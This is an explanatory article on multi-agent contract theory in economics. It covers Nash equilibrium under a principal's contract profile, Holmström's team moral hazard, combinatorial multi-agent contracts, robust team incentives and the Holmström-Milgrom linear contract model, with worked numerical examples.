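# Contracts for several competing agents: Nash equilibrium under the principal's contract, and when one contract should serve all

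## The problem: one principal, several agents, and the order of moves

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to pay people for work the payer cannot fully watch. In its basic model, a principal designs a contract, an agent accepts it and chooses how much effort to put in, and the principal pays the agent as the contract specifies. Economists worked out the case of a single agent from the 1970s on, and in the 1980s Bengt Holmström, Dilip Mookherjee, Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, among others, studied a principal who hires several agents at once. Examples include an employer with a sales force, a stock exchange that pays several firms to quote prices, and an electricity utility that pays households to use less at peak hours.

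Having several agents makes the problem harder because one agent's effort can change what another earns. Each agent then has to guess the others' efforts to choose their own sensibly, and the principal has to predict the resulting equilibrium before she decides what to pay. Common agency is a different problem, in which several principals contract with the same agent.

### Who moves when

Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, sets out the moves for one agent. The principal offers a contract and the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts chooses an effort e, chance adds noise θ, both sides see the result x = e + θ, and the principal pays. She sees neither e nor θ, so she can tie pay only to x, which must be verifiable, meaning that either side could prove it to a court. Economists call this situation moral hazard, or the second best. The first best is the benchmark in which the principal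 can dictate efforts directly.

With several agents, the order of moves stays the same, except that the principal makes all the offers at once and the agents then choose their efforts without seeing one another's. The list of all the agents' contracts is the contract profile. In *Contracting theory with competitive interacting Agents* (Elie and Possamaï, 2016), the principal announces the whole profile at the start and can commit to it. Commitment matters because a principal who already has the output would rather keep the money than pay the agents.

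Whether the announcement is public also matters, because an agent who cannot see the others' contracts has to guess at them. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, found that public and private offers lead to inefficiency for different reasons. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, studied "divide and conquer" offers, which treat some agents better in order to win over the rest cheaply. Such offers can arise in equilibrium when they are public, but not when they are private and an agent who receives a surprising offer assumes that the others' offers have not changed. Public offers are the standard assumption in what follows.

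A profile has to meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that each agent get at least what refusing the contract would give. The other condition concerns effort. An agent's best-reaction function gives the agent's best effort, under the announced profile, for each choice the others might make. A Nash equilibrium is a set of efforts in which each agent's effort is a best reaction to the others'. In symbols, efforts â₁, …, âₙ form a Nash equilibrium when

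Uᵢ(âᵢ, â₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(aᵢ, â₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative effort aᵢ, where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff and â₋ᵢ stands for the efforts of everyone else. Hernández-Santibáñez (2022), in *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure*, combines the two conditions: the principal may offer only profiles with at least one Nash equilibrium in which every agent reaches the value of refusing. She can then simply recommend those efforts, and no agent who expects the others to follow the recommendation has a reason to depart from it.

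### Why the solution runs backwards

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits first and the others respond after seeing that commitment. *Incentive Mechanisms for Participatory Sensing* (2015), a survey of ways to pay phone owners for data, describes it as one leader facing a set of followers. When the followers are competing agents, they also play against each other, so there is a Nash game inside the Stackelberg game.

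The principal cannot evaluate a profile until she knows what efforts it will bring, so she works backwards. For each profile the agents would accept, she works out every agent's best reaction, finds the efforts that are best reactions to one another, and computes her own payoff from them. She then picks the profile with the highest payoff. *A tale of a Principal and many many Agents* (2016) describes this method first for one agent, where the inner step is a single best reaction, and then for several, where that step becomes a Nash equilibrium.

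If the principal treated the agents' efforts as given, instead of working out their equilibrium under each contract, every cut in pay would seem to raise her profit. She would then offer nothing, and nobody would work.

Some contract profiles have no equilibrium. Elie and Possamaï rule these out, arguing that a principal would never offer a contract under which she could not tell how much work she would get. *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents* (2018), in which the principal faces infinitely many agents, also excludes them, to avoid the question of whether an equilibrium exists.

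### A shared pool, worked in full

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2012), in *Crowdsourcing to Smartphones*, studied a platform that pays phone owners to collect data. The platform announces a total reward, and the owners split it in proportion to the time each one puts in. A stripped-down version has two agents, a pool P, and a cost of 1 for each unit of output. If the agents produce a₁ and a₂, agent 1 ends up with

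P·a₁/(a₁ + a₂) − a₁.

One more unit of output raises agent 1's share of the pool by P·a₂/(a₁ + a₂)² and costs 1. Setting the two equal gives (a₁ + a₂)² = P·a₂, and so the best reaction is

a₁ = √(P·a₂) − a₂,

as long as a₂ is below P. Against a rival who produces P or more, agent 1 does best to stay idle. Agent 2's best reaction is the same with the subscripts swapped.

Take P = 50. An agent's best response is 8 units if the rival produces 2, 12 if the rival produces 8, and about 12.5 if the rival produces 12. If the rival produces 12.5, the best response is exactly 12.5, so both agents produce 12.5 in equilibrium. In general, the two best-response conditions make a₁ + a₂ equal to both √(P·a₂) and √(P·a₁), so the outputs must be the same, and 2a = √(P·a) gives a = P/4. Both agents producing nothing is not an equilibrium, because either could then take the entire pool by producing a tiny amount.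 Yang and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique for any number of agents with any unit costs.

Suppose total output y is worth 20√y to the principal. She knows that a pool of P leads the agents to produce y = P/2, so she chooses P to maximise 20√(P/2) − P.

| Pool P | Output of each agent | Total output | Value to principal | Net of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.5 | 9 | 60 | 42 |
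| 32 | 8 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 72 | 18 | 36 | 120 | 48 |
| 98 | 24.5 | 49 | 140 | 42 |

The best pool is 50. Each agent receives 25, spends 12.5 on effort and keeps 12.5, so both accept if refusing is worth nothing. If refusing were worth 15 to each, the participation constraint would bind, and the principal would have to raise the pool to 60 and would net about 49.5.

Holmstrom solves such problems in an equivalent way. He first finds the cheapest contract that induces a given effort, then chooses the effort. Here y units require a pool of 2y, so the principal maximises 20√y − 2y and again chooses 25 units.

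In the first best, the principal could dictate output and pay only its cost, so she would maximise 20√y − y, order 100 units and net 100. With the pool she pays 2 for every unit that costs 1 to make, and the agents keep the difference. She could recover it by charging each agent an entry fee of 50 and offering a pool of 200. Each agent would then produce 50 units and break even, and she would net the full 100. Limited liability, the rule that payments to agents cannot be negative, forbids this fee, because an agent who signed and then produced nothing would owe her money.

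Output reveals effort exactly in this example, so effort is not strictly hidden. A principal free to write any rule could pay each agent a little over 50 for producing 50 units and nothing otherwise. She loses out because she pays through a pool. Hidden effort starts to reduce her payoff once output is a noisy measure of effort.

### Noise and risk

When a result depends partly on chance, pay tied to that result is risky, and most people want compensation for bearing risk. The certainty equivalent of a risky payment is the sure payment that the agent values equally. Many of the models assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means the exponential utility u(m) = −exp(−r·m), where a larger r means a more cautious agent. With this utility, an agent's attitude to a gamble does not depend on wealth, so adding a fixed sum to their pay does not change their choice of effort. If the payment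 is also normally distributed, its certainty equivalent is its mean minus r/2 times its variance. For an agent with r = 0.1, a payment with mean 100 and variance 100 has a certainty equivalent of 95.

Suppose pay is linear, s = αx + β. The slope α is the amount by which pay rises when the measured result rises by one unit. Holmstrom gives the agent's certainty equivalent, after the cost of effort c(e), as

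αe + β − ½·r·α²·σ² − c(e),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A steeper slope makes effort pay better and makes income riskier. The participation constraint passes the cost of that risk on to the principal, who has to raise β until the agent will sign.

With two agents, pay can depend on both results. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* write agent 1's pay as w₁ = z₁ + v₁q₁ + u₁q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, with a matching formula for agent 2. The principal's contract must then meet two conditions. The efforts must form a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's certainty equivalent must be at least zero, the value of refusing. If u₁ is negative, a good result by agent 2 lowers agent 1's pay. This contract and the shared pool are both forms of relative performance evaluation, in which an agent's pay depends on how their result compares with the others'.

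### Three things called "the contract"

Writers on this subject use the word "contract" in different senses. Hernández-Santibáñez uses it for one agent's pay and also, when the meaning is clear, for the list of all the agents' pay. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, use it for a list of shares (α₁, …, αₙ), in which agent i receives the fraction αᵢ of a joint reward. *Finite-State Contract Theory with a Principal and a Field of Agents* uses it for a single rule that applies to an entire population. A statement about "the optimal contract" can therefore concern one agent's pay, every agent's pay, or a rule that all agents share.

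A contract profile is a list of the payment rules the principal offers, with one entry per agent. Under a common contract, every entry is the same rule, so equal results in equal circumstances earn equal pay. Under personalised contracts, the rules may differ from agent to agent.

A common contract does not guarantee equal incomes. Suppose the pool is still 50, but agent 1's cost per unit of output is 1 and agent 2's is 3. In equilibrium they produce 9.375 and 3.125 units and receive 37.5 and 12.5. The contract is still common because it would pay agent 2 as much as agent 1 for the same output. If the principal instead counted each of agent 2's units three times when dividing the pool, the contracts would be personalised. Each agent would then receive 25, and total output would rise from 12.5 to about 16.7 at no extra cost to the principal.

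### When the agents could settle in more than one place

The shared pool has exactly one equilibrium whatever its size, but many other contracts have several, some much worse for the principal than others. Partial implementation means making the desired efforts an equilibrium, possibly one of several. Unique implementation means making them the only equilibrium. Georgiadis calls this full implementation in the lecture notes *Module 8*.

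Much of the theory requires only partial implementation and adds a rule for choosing among equilibria. Elie and Possamaï suppose that the agents share a ranking of equilibria, for instance by their total utility, and break ties in the principal's favour. Hernández-Santibáñez assumes that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers. *Contracting for Coordination* is more cautious, and its principal judges her offers by the lowest payoff she could receive in any resulting equilibrium.

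Predicting that the agents will play a Nash equilibrium in definite efforts is a modelling choice. Dütting and colleagues point out that a principal can sometimes do strictly better by getting the agents to randomise, perhaps in a coordinated way. They also prove that if the agents' actions have diminishing returns, the gain is at most a constant factor, however many agents there are. This is a good reason to keep the simpler concept, at least when returns are diminishing.

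Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, separates two powers a principal may or may not have: steering the agents to the equilibrium she prefers, and offering different contracts to different agents. These powers interact. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that when the principal wants all the agents to do the same thing in the only equilibrium, the best scheme may still have to reward identical agents differently.

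Two questions therefore arise in every model, whether the agents are salespeople on bonuses or fund managers watching each other's returns. What effort levels do the agents settle on once the principal has announced the contract profile? Given how they respond, does she do best by offering everyone the same contract?

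## A team paid from one shared output

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is about agents who jointly produce one output. Everyone can see the total but not each member's effort, so pay can depend only on the total. Partners in a law firm who split its profit are roughly in this position. Holmström showed that if the members always divide the whole output among themselves, they will not all work as hard as would be best for the group. He also showed that this problem can be solved if someone outside the team can keep part of the output.

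### Why sharing out everything fails

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills gaps in Holmström's proof, models n agents whose efforts a₁, …, aₙ produce a total output x. Effort aᵢ costs agent i vᵢ(aᵢ), and a sharing rule pays agent i sᵢ(x). The rule is budget-balanced if the payments add up to x for every x.

Efforts are efficient when they maximise the total surplus, meaning output minus everyone's effort costs. At that point a little more effort by any agent adds as much to output as it costs:

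∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

In a Nash equilibrium, each agent weighs the same cost against the rise in their own pay:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

The same efforts can satisfy both conditions only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every agent, meaning that one more dollar of output raises each agent's pay by a dollar. But if the payments always add up to x, that extra dollar of output raises them by only one dollar in total. With two or more agents, these requirements contradict each other, so no differentiable budget-balanced rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

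Border calls this a "fake proof" because the team might choose a rule with jumps. His full proof covers every rule. Suppose output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount ε. Any agent could have caused this by working a little less, and nobody can tell which one did. Every agent's pay therefore has to fall by at least as much as that agent would have saved by slacking. Near the efficient efforts, an agent who lets output drop by ε saves about ε in effort cost, because marginal cost equals marginal product there. Total pay would have to fall by about nε to deter everyone, but budget balance lets it fall by only ε.

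Both arguments assume that agents are risk neutral. Rasmusen (1987) showed that the theorem can fail when team members dislike risk. When output is too low, such a team can take everything from one member picked at random and give it to the others. The payments still add up to the output, and the fear of being picked can keep everyone working.

### Two agents who split the output

Suppose two agents produce output Q = a₁ + a₂, and effort a costs the agent who exerts it a²/2. Efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2, a cost of ½ each and a surplus of 1.

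If the two agents split the output equally, agent 1 nets (a₁ + a₂)/2 − a₁²/2. This is highest at a₁ = ½, whatever agent 2 does, so the best-reaction function is flat and the only equilibrium is an effort of ½ each. Output is 1, each agent's cost is ⅛, and the surplus is 0.75. Each agent nets 0.375, although both would net 0.5 if both chose an effort of 1. Neither will work harder alone, because an agent who does so bears the whole cost of the extra effort but gets only half of the extra output, a problem economists call free riding.

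Identical partners who divide all their output in fixed shares get the largest surplus by dividing it equally. An agent with share α chooses effort α, so total output stays at 1 however the agents divide it, but the total cost of effort rises as the shares become more unequal. A 60:40 split gives a surplus of 0.74, and giving everything to one agent gives 0.5.

Free riding gets worse as the team grows. With n such agents and equal shares, each chooses effort 1/n, so total output is 1 for a team of any size. Ten agents produce a surplus of 0.95, compared with 5 at the first best.

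### Someone who can keep the money

Holmström's remedy is a principal, called a budget breaker, who does not have to pay out exactly what the team produces. She could promise each agent the entire output Q minus a fixed fee z. In the example, each agent then chooses effort 1 whatever the other does. With z = 1, the principal collects an output of 2 and two fees of 1, pays each agent 2, and breaks even. According to the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, whenever the efficient surplus is positive, there are fees that cover the payments and that every agent will accept.

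This scheme has exactly one equilibrium, which is efficient, but the scheme has two practical faults. If output is zero, each agent owes the principal 1, which limited liability forbids. The principal also earns less the more the team produces. With z = 1 she nets 2 − Q, so she would gain by bribing an agent to slack. Holmström's principal does not watch the agents, whereas Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an owner should receive the profit so that she has a reason to watch the workers.

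A target bonus avoids negative payments. Border's version pays each agent a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. It works if each bonus is larger than that agent's cost of effort and the bonuses together total less than the output.

Suppose each agent gets a bonus of 1, the most the team's output can cover, if Q reaches 2. If agent 2 works at 1, agent 1 nets ½ by doing the same and at most zero by doing less, so (1, 1) is an equilibrium. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 would have to supply 2 units of effort at a cost of 2 to win a bonus of 1, so (0, 0) is also an equilibrium. Unequal efforts such as 1.3 and 0.7 can be equilibria too, because an agent will make up any shortfall of up to about 1.41. Cutting the bonus to just over ½ removes nearly all of these unequal equilibria and leaves the principal almost the whole surplus of 1, but (0, 0) remains an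 equilibrium. As noted above, Winter addresses a similar problem by rewarding identical agents differently.

*Moral Hazard* also interprets the bonus scheme as debt. Suppose the firm promises bonuses of 0.9 each and owes its creditors 0.2. If output reaches 2, everyone gets what they were promised. If it falls short, the creditors take all of it. This works well only if output depends on effort alone, because otherwise a team that worked hard could lose its bonuses through bad luck.

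A team can still get close to efficiency without an outsider if its members can pay large fines. *Moral Hazard* sets out a scheme by Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews (1993) for the same two agents. Agent 1 chooses effort 1 with probability 1 − ε and effort 0 with a small probability ε. If output Q is at least 1, agent 1 receives (Q − 1)²/2 and agent 2 gets the rest. If Q is below 1, agent 1 gets all the output and agent 2 pays agent 1 a fine k.

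When agent 2 chooses effort 1, agent 1's pay exactly covers the cost of any effort, so agent 1 is willing to randomise. Agent 2 can always avoid the fine k by choosing effort 1, and will do so if k is at least ½ + 1/(4ε). With ε = 0.1, a fine of 3 is enough and the expected surplus is 0.95. With ε = 0.01, the fine must be at least 25.5 and the expected surplus is 0.995. Although the agents are identical, agent 1 gets no net gain and agent 2 gets the whole surplus.

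### Which agents to hire

In the examples so far, the principal wants both agents to work. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal who also has to decide whom to hire. Agent i either works, at a cost cᵢ, or does not. The project succeeds with probability f(S) when S is the set of agents who work, and success is worth 1 to the principal. She pays agent i a share αᵢ if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, since paying for failure would cost her money and weaken the incentive to work. Her expected payoff is (1 − Σαᵢ)·f(S).

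A hired agent works if

αᵢ·f(S) − cᵢ ≥ αᵢ·f(S without i),

and an agent outside S must likewise prefer to stay idle. The smallest share that persuades agent i is therefore αᵢ = cᵢ/mᵢ, where mᵢ = f(S) − f(S without i) is the agent's marginal contribution. The principal looks for the set S that maximises

(1 − Σ cᵢ/mᵢ)·f(S).

In the paper's example, two agents each have a cost of 0.25 for working on a project worth 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one of them works and 0.75 if both do. A single agent needs a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which leaves the principal 0.25 on average. If she wants both to work, each adds only 0.25 to the chance of success and so needs a share of 1. She would have to promise twice what the project is worth, so she hires only one. If she had to offer both agents the same share, she could not earn anything, because neither would work for a share below 0.5,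 and giving both 0.5 uses up the whole reward.

The answer changes when each agent's work is worth more if the other also works. Suppose effort costs each agent 0.1, one agent alone succeeds with probability 0.2, and both together succeed with probability 0.8. If one agent works, the other's effort adds 0.6 to the probability of success, so each needs a share of only one sixth. The principal keeps about 0.53 on average by hiring both on equal terms, against 0.1 with one agent. Equal shares are her best choice, although they also allow an equilibrium in which neither agent works.

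For any given shares, there is a simple way to find an equilibrium. Define

P(S) = f(S) − Σ cᵢ/αᵢ,

with the sum running over the agents in S. When one agent switches between working and idling, P changes by exactly that agent's gain divided by αᵢ. A set S that maximises P is therefore an equilibrium, because any switch that paid an agent would also raise P. The principal's own problem is harder, since n agents can form 2ⁿ teams, which is over a billion for n = 30. How close a fast algorithm can get to her best contract depends on how the agents' contributions combine. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, gives the standard classes.

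| Type of reward | Meaning | What a fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Each agent adds a fixed amount | As close to the best as desired, though finding the exact best is NP-hard |
| Submodular | An agent adds less to a larger team | A constant fraction of the best |
| XOS | The highest of several additive functions | A constant fraction, if it can ask which team is worth most at given prices |
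| Subadditive | Two groups together achieve no more than the sum of what each achieves alone | A fraction of about 1/√n |
| Supermodular | An agent adds more to a larger team | No constant fraction, unless P = NP |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast exact method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. P = NP is the conjecture that such methods exist, and few experts believe it.

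The result for submodular rewards starts from a team S in which each member i makes a contribution mᵢ of at least √(2cᵢ·f(S)). Member i's share, cᵢ/mᵢ, is then at most mᵢ/(2f(S)). With diminishing returns the contributions add up to at most f(S), so the shares add up to at most one half, and the principal keeps at least half of f(S).

To find a team of this kind, the algorithm gives each agent a price proportional to the square root of their cost, finds a team that is worth as much as possible at those prices, and removes members until the rest meet the condition. In the simplified version of the proof, the principal gets at least 1/128 of her best possible payoff in the worst case, and she could do much better in an actual instance. Dütting and colleagues also constructed submodular cases where getting within about 3% of the best contract would take exponentially many queries about f.

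### Agents who randomise or learn

These guarantees are relative to the best payoff the principal could get if every agent made a definite choice, but she can sometimes do better if the agents randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent randomises independently. In a correlated equilibrium, someone draws a plan at random and tells each agent their part, and no agent gains by departing from it. A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no agent would want to opt out before hearing their part. Agents who are still learning the game by trial and error tend to end up in equilibria of this last type.

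In their 2025 work on lifting theorems, Dütting and colleagues proved that this gain is at most a constant factor for submodular and XOS rewards, even for coarse correlated equilibria. The algorithms above therefore also keep their guarantees, up to a constant, against the best coarse correlated equilibrium.

The robustness theorem matters more to a principal who worries about which equilibrium she will get. For submodular rewards, she can modify a contract that has one good equilibrium so that every coarse correlated equilibrium of the new contract gives her at least a constant fraction of the original payoff. This is weaker than unique implementation, because the agents may still reach different equilibria. No such guarantee is possible for XOS rewards. For supermodular rewards, when each agent chooses only whether to work, randomising gains the principal nothing. For rewards with no structure,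 the gain can be unbounded even with only four agents.

*Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Ezra, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) shows that two agents are enough to make the problem hard when each can choose among many actions. Under supermodular rewards, the principal's best equilibrium for a given contract is easy to find by starting with everyone taking every action and letting agents drop actions until nobody wants to drop any more. The best contract is harder to find. Two agents can produce exponentially many critical contracts, which are the smallest shares that support each possible equilibrium, so listing them all and picking the best can take exponential time. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff.

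For some submodular rewards, there are few critical contracts, but the principal cannot quickly find which of a contract's equilibria is best for her. For others, there are also few critical contracts and she can find the best equilibrium of each, but the difficulty is finding the critical contracts themselves. Ezra and colleagues also found the algorithm that achieves the 1/√n guarantee for subadditive rewards, which matches a limit that Dütting and colleagues had already proved. The same result bounds how much the principal can lose by paying everyone she hires equally.

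Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, trained a neural network to propose contracts for Holmström's problem. A second, already trained network predicts the equilibrium each contract would produce, and the first learns from how that prediction shifts when the contract changes. They used correlated and coarse correlated equilibria because Nash equilibria are hard to compute and can appear or vanish abruptly as a contract changes. One network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player, but the method has no worst-case guarantees like those above.

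### A principal who does not know what the team can do

A principal who uses any of these methods needs to know what the agents can do and what each action costs them. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, drop that requirement. Their principal knows some of the agents' possible actions and suspects that the agents know of others. She has no probabilities for the unknown actions, so she judges each contract by the profit it guarantees whatever they turn out to be. The agents are risk neutral, and payments cannot be negative. The 2017 working paper gives the example of an airline that uses one contract for all its cabin crews, who face different aircraft, passengers and delays.

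In a tournament between two agents, whoever produces more wins a bonus b, and a tie splits it. Suppose each agent also has a free action that the principal does not know about, such as taking credit for the other's work. This action wins the tournament against any action she knows about, but if both agents use it, the team produces nothing. Each agent does at least as well by using it, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both use it, so the principal gets no output and still pays b.

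Dai and Toikka show that a similar problem can arise under any contract that leaves agents disagreeing about which results are better. The principal can rule it out only by paying each agent a fixed share of one total, plus any fixed pay, so that the agents' pay rises and falls together. This holds even if she can measure each agent's output separately.

The principal must still decide how the agents' total pay should depend on output. A result by Gabriel Carroll (2015) for a single agent extends to teams. If the agents together receive a fraction β of the output, they cannot raise their total pay without raising the principal's profit in the same proportion. Under a non-linear rule, some action unknown to the principal might raise their pay and lower her profit. Some linear contract therefore always gives her the best profit guarantee.

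If agent i gets a fraction αᵢ of the agents' total, a linear contract that guarantees her any profit guarantees

(1 − β) · max [ E(v) − Σ cᵢ/(β·αᵢ) ],

where E(v) is the expected value of output and the maximum runs over the actions she knows about. The costs are divided by the shares because of free riding.

When the two partners split their output equally and each exerts effort ½, they produce 1 in total and each bears a cost of ⅛. Suppose agent 1 discovers a free action that lowers output by ¼. Switching would cut agent 1's pay by ⅛, which equals the effort cost saved, so agent 1 is willing to switch. If agent 2 discovers a similar action and also switches, output drops to ½. Equal shares produce a surplus of 0.75 if the partners have no actions beyond the known efforts, but guarantee only 0.5.

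Suppose a principal hires these two agents and knows only about the efforts in the example, restricted to a fine grid because the theorem assumes finitely many actions. Her best guarantee is ⅛, which she gets by paying out half the output. How the agents divide that half makes no difference to her. If they split it equally and turn out to have no other actions, each works at ¼, output is ½, and she keeps ¼.

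When the agents' costs differ, the best shares are proportional to the square roots of their costs in the action profile that attains the guarantee, so an agent whose action costs four times as much as another's gets twice the share. The principal can guarantee herself a profit only if some known action profile produces more than (Σ√cᵢ)², which is a stricter test than producing more than the sum of the costs. If she knew only of efforts of 1 each, the threshold would be 2. The team produces exactly 2, so she could not guarantee herself any profit even though the team's surplus is 1.

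The result depends on what the principal can ask and what she is sure of. Dai and Toikka assume that the principal cannot ask the agents which actions they have. If she could, there would be an equilibrium in which the agents told the truth, and she would face the standard problem.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation*, considered a principal who is unsure of the agents' actions but knows that they work independently, so neither can sabotage the other. She should still link their pay, but with two identical agents and two possible results for each, the best contract is no longer linear in team output. She can set each agent's pay so that its expected value stays the same as long as the other agent works, which leaves the incentive to work unchanged. If both slack, which is the case she is guarding against, she pays each less than she would if their pay were separate.

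## The Holmström-Milgrom model: why pay can be linear in total results

Dai and Toikka's principal chooses linear pay because she does not know what her agents can do. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) gives an earlier, different reason. Its principal knows everything about the agent except effort, and the agent works for a long time and can adjust that effort as results come in. If the agent's attitude to risk does not depend on wealth and the job stays the same throughout, the best contract is linear in total results.

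The model has one agent, but adding a second is easy. The principal can then use each agent's result to judge how lucky the other was.

### A penalty that almost never applies

Linear pay needs an explanation because it is not the best contract in the simplest model, where an agent chooses effort e once and the noise in the result is normally distributed. James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that this problem has no best contract. The principal can get as close as she likes to the first best by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe penalty if the result is extremely low.

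Suppose effort costs the agent e²/2, the agent's risk aversion r is 2, and the noise has variance 1. In the first best, the agent's effort is 1 and the surplus is ½. The best linear contract has a slope of 1/3 and gives the principal only 1/6. If she instead pays a wage w and takes back D whenever the result is below a cutoff z, the agent's certainty equivalent is

w − e²/2 − ½·ln[1 + (exp(2D) − 1)·Φ(z − e)],

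where Φ(z − e) is the probability that noise pushes the result below z. In each row of the table, D is just large enough to make an effort of 1 the agent's best choice, and w is just high enough for the agent to sign.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the expected result | Penalty D | Chance that a working agent pays it | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 3 in 10 million | 0.256 |
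| 10 | 25.9 | 8 in 10²⁴ | 0.390 |
| 100 | 2,501 | Practically zero | 0.490 |

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why this works. When noise is normally distributed, very low results are strong evidence of slacking. In the example, a result 10 standard deviations below what an effort of 1 should produce is about 13,000 times as likely if the agent did nothing. A penalty for such a result barely affects a hard-working agent but is a real threat to a lazy one. Exponential utility has no lower bound, so however rare the penalty is, the principal can make it harsh enough to matter.

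Limited liability would rule out these penalties. Azevedo and Wolff (2025) studied the one-shot problem with a minimum payment. They found that if the agent has logarithmic utility and output is normally distributed, the best contract is either linear or shaped like a stock option, flat up to some result and linear above it.

Holmström calls Mirrlees's example extremely unrealistic, but he did not think this justified assuming linear pay. He and Milgrom looked for the assumption that produced the odd answer. They concluded that it was the imbalance between the agent's choices and the principal's. The agent chooses a single number, while the principal can choose a different payment for every possible result. She can therefore exploit fine details of the noise, and the agent cannot respond.

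### An agent who watches the running total

Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, may hold sales back to get a head start on the next month. Holmström also notes in his MIT lectures that a contract with a jump in pay fails even if the agent can make only a small, costly adjustment at the last minute.

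Mirrlees's penalty does badly against an agent like this. Suppose the agent in the example works for a year and sees the running total all along, while noise builds up steadily to a variance of 1. With these numbers, the agent's certainty equivalent from any contract S, just before starting work, is

−ln E[exp(−S(B))],

where B is the total the agent would produce without any effort, a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent's best effort at any moment equals the amount by which one more unit of output would raise the certainty equivalent at that moment.

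Under the penalty of 25.9, the agent's best effort at the start of the year is about 0.0000002. The agent can wait to start working until the total has fallen so far that the penalty is a serious threat. That almost never happens, so the principal pays a wage of 0.61 and gets practically nothing for it. Under the penalty of 7.3, the agent starts with an effort of 0.19, whereas the same contract would induce an effort of 1 from an agent who had to choose a single effort level for the whole year.

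A linear contract with a slope of 1/3 induces an effort of 1/3 at every moment, whatever the total so far.

### Paying by how often each result occurred

The model starts with a single period that has N + 1 possible results, such as different levels of profit. The agent chooses the probabilities p of these results directly, at a monetary cost c(p). The principal can see the result but not the probabilities.

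If she wants the agent to choose particular probabilities, none of them zero, only one list of payments will do. Hellwig and Schmidt (2002), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmstrom-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, examined the foundations of the model, and their working paper, Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), restates the payment for result i as

sᵢ = c(p) − (1/r)·ln(1 − r·cᵢ + r·Σ pⱼcⱼ),

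where cᵢ is the marginal cost of making result i more likely. These payments leave the agent exactly as well off as refusing, when refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose each day ends with either a sale or no sale, the agent's risk aversion is 1, and the effort cost of making a sale with probability p is p²/2. The principal wants p to be 0.3. The formula, with 1 added to each payment because the agent could earn 1 a day elsewhere, gives 0.959 for a day without a sale and 1.281 for a day with one. The agent therefore gets 0.959 a day plus a commission of 0.322 per sale.

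Now suppose the agent does this job for 250 days and sees each day's result before choosing the next day's effort. The principal gains nothing by making Tuesday's terms depend on Monday's result, because an agent with constant absolute risk aversion values the promise of better terms on Tuesday exactly as much as its certainty equivalent in cash on Monday. Money already earned does not change the agent's choices either. The principal therefore faces the same problem every day and does best by repeating the same one-day contract. If the agent makes 80 sales in total, the total pay is 250 × 0.959 + 80 × 0.322, or about 265.5.

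Holmström and Milgrom describe this contract as a linear function of accounts, each of which counts how often one kind of result has occurred. They call this aggregation, because the principal can ignore the order of the results and keep the same few totals however long the job lasts. Aggregation is consistent with Holmström's earlier informativeness principle, under which pay should depend on anything that carries further information about effort. This is because the principal wants the same effort every day, and the dates of the sales do not help her to check that.

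Pay that is linear in accounts need not be linear in total profit. Suppose a day's profit can be 0, 1 or 2, and the payments that induce the right effort are 0, 1 and 3. The agent earns 2 for two days with a profit of 1 each, but 3 for one day with a profit of 0 and one with a profit of 2, although total profit is the same. With only two possible daily results, pay that is linear in accounts is also linear in total profit, because the number of successes determines the total.

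### Continuous time

Holmstrom and Milgrom get pay that is linear in profit itself by letting the agent act continuously. The running total X follows a Brownian motion, a random path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed. The agent controls the drift a, the average rate at which X grows, at a cost of c(a) per unit of time, but cannot change the variance σ². The job lasts one unit of time.

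If a contract induces the agent to choose the drift a(t) and leaves the agent just willing to sign, the total payment must be

s = ∫ c(a) dt + ∫ c′(a)(dX − a dt) + (r/2)·σ²·∫ c′(a)² dt.

The first term repays the cost of effort. The second gives the agent a reason to exert it, by rewarding results above what the principal expects and punishing results below. It averages zero, but it makes pay risky, and the third term compensates the agent for that risk. The principal's expected payoff is therefore the expected value of

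∫ [ a − c(a) − (r/2)·σ²·c′(a)² ] dt.

The expression in brackets is the same function of a at every moment, whatever has happened so far, so the principal maximises the integral by inducing the same effort a* throughout. Since c′(a*) is then constant, the payment is c′(a*) times the final total X, plus a fixed sum. It is linear in X even though the principal could have used any contract, including one that depended on the whole path of X.

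If effort costs ka²/2, the expression in brackets is a − ka²/2 − (r/2)σ²k²a². It is highest when

α = k·a* = 1/(1 + r·k·σ²),

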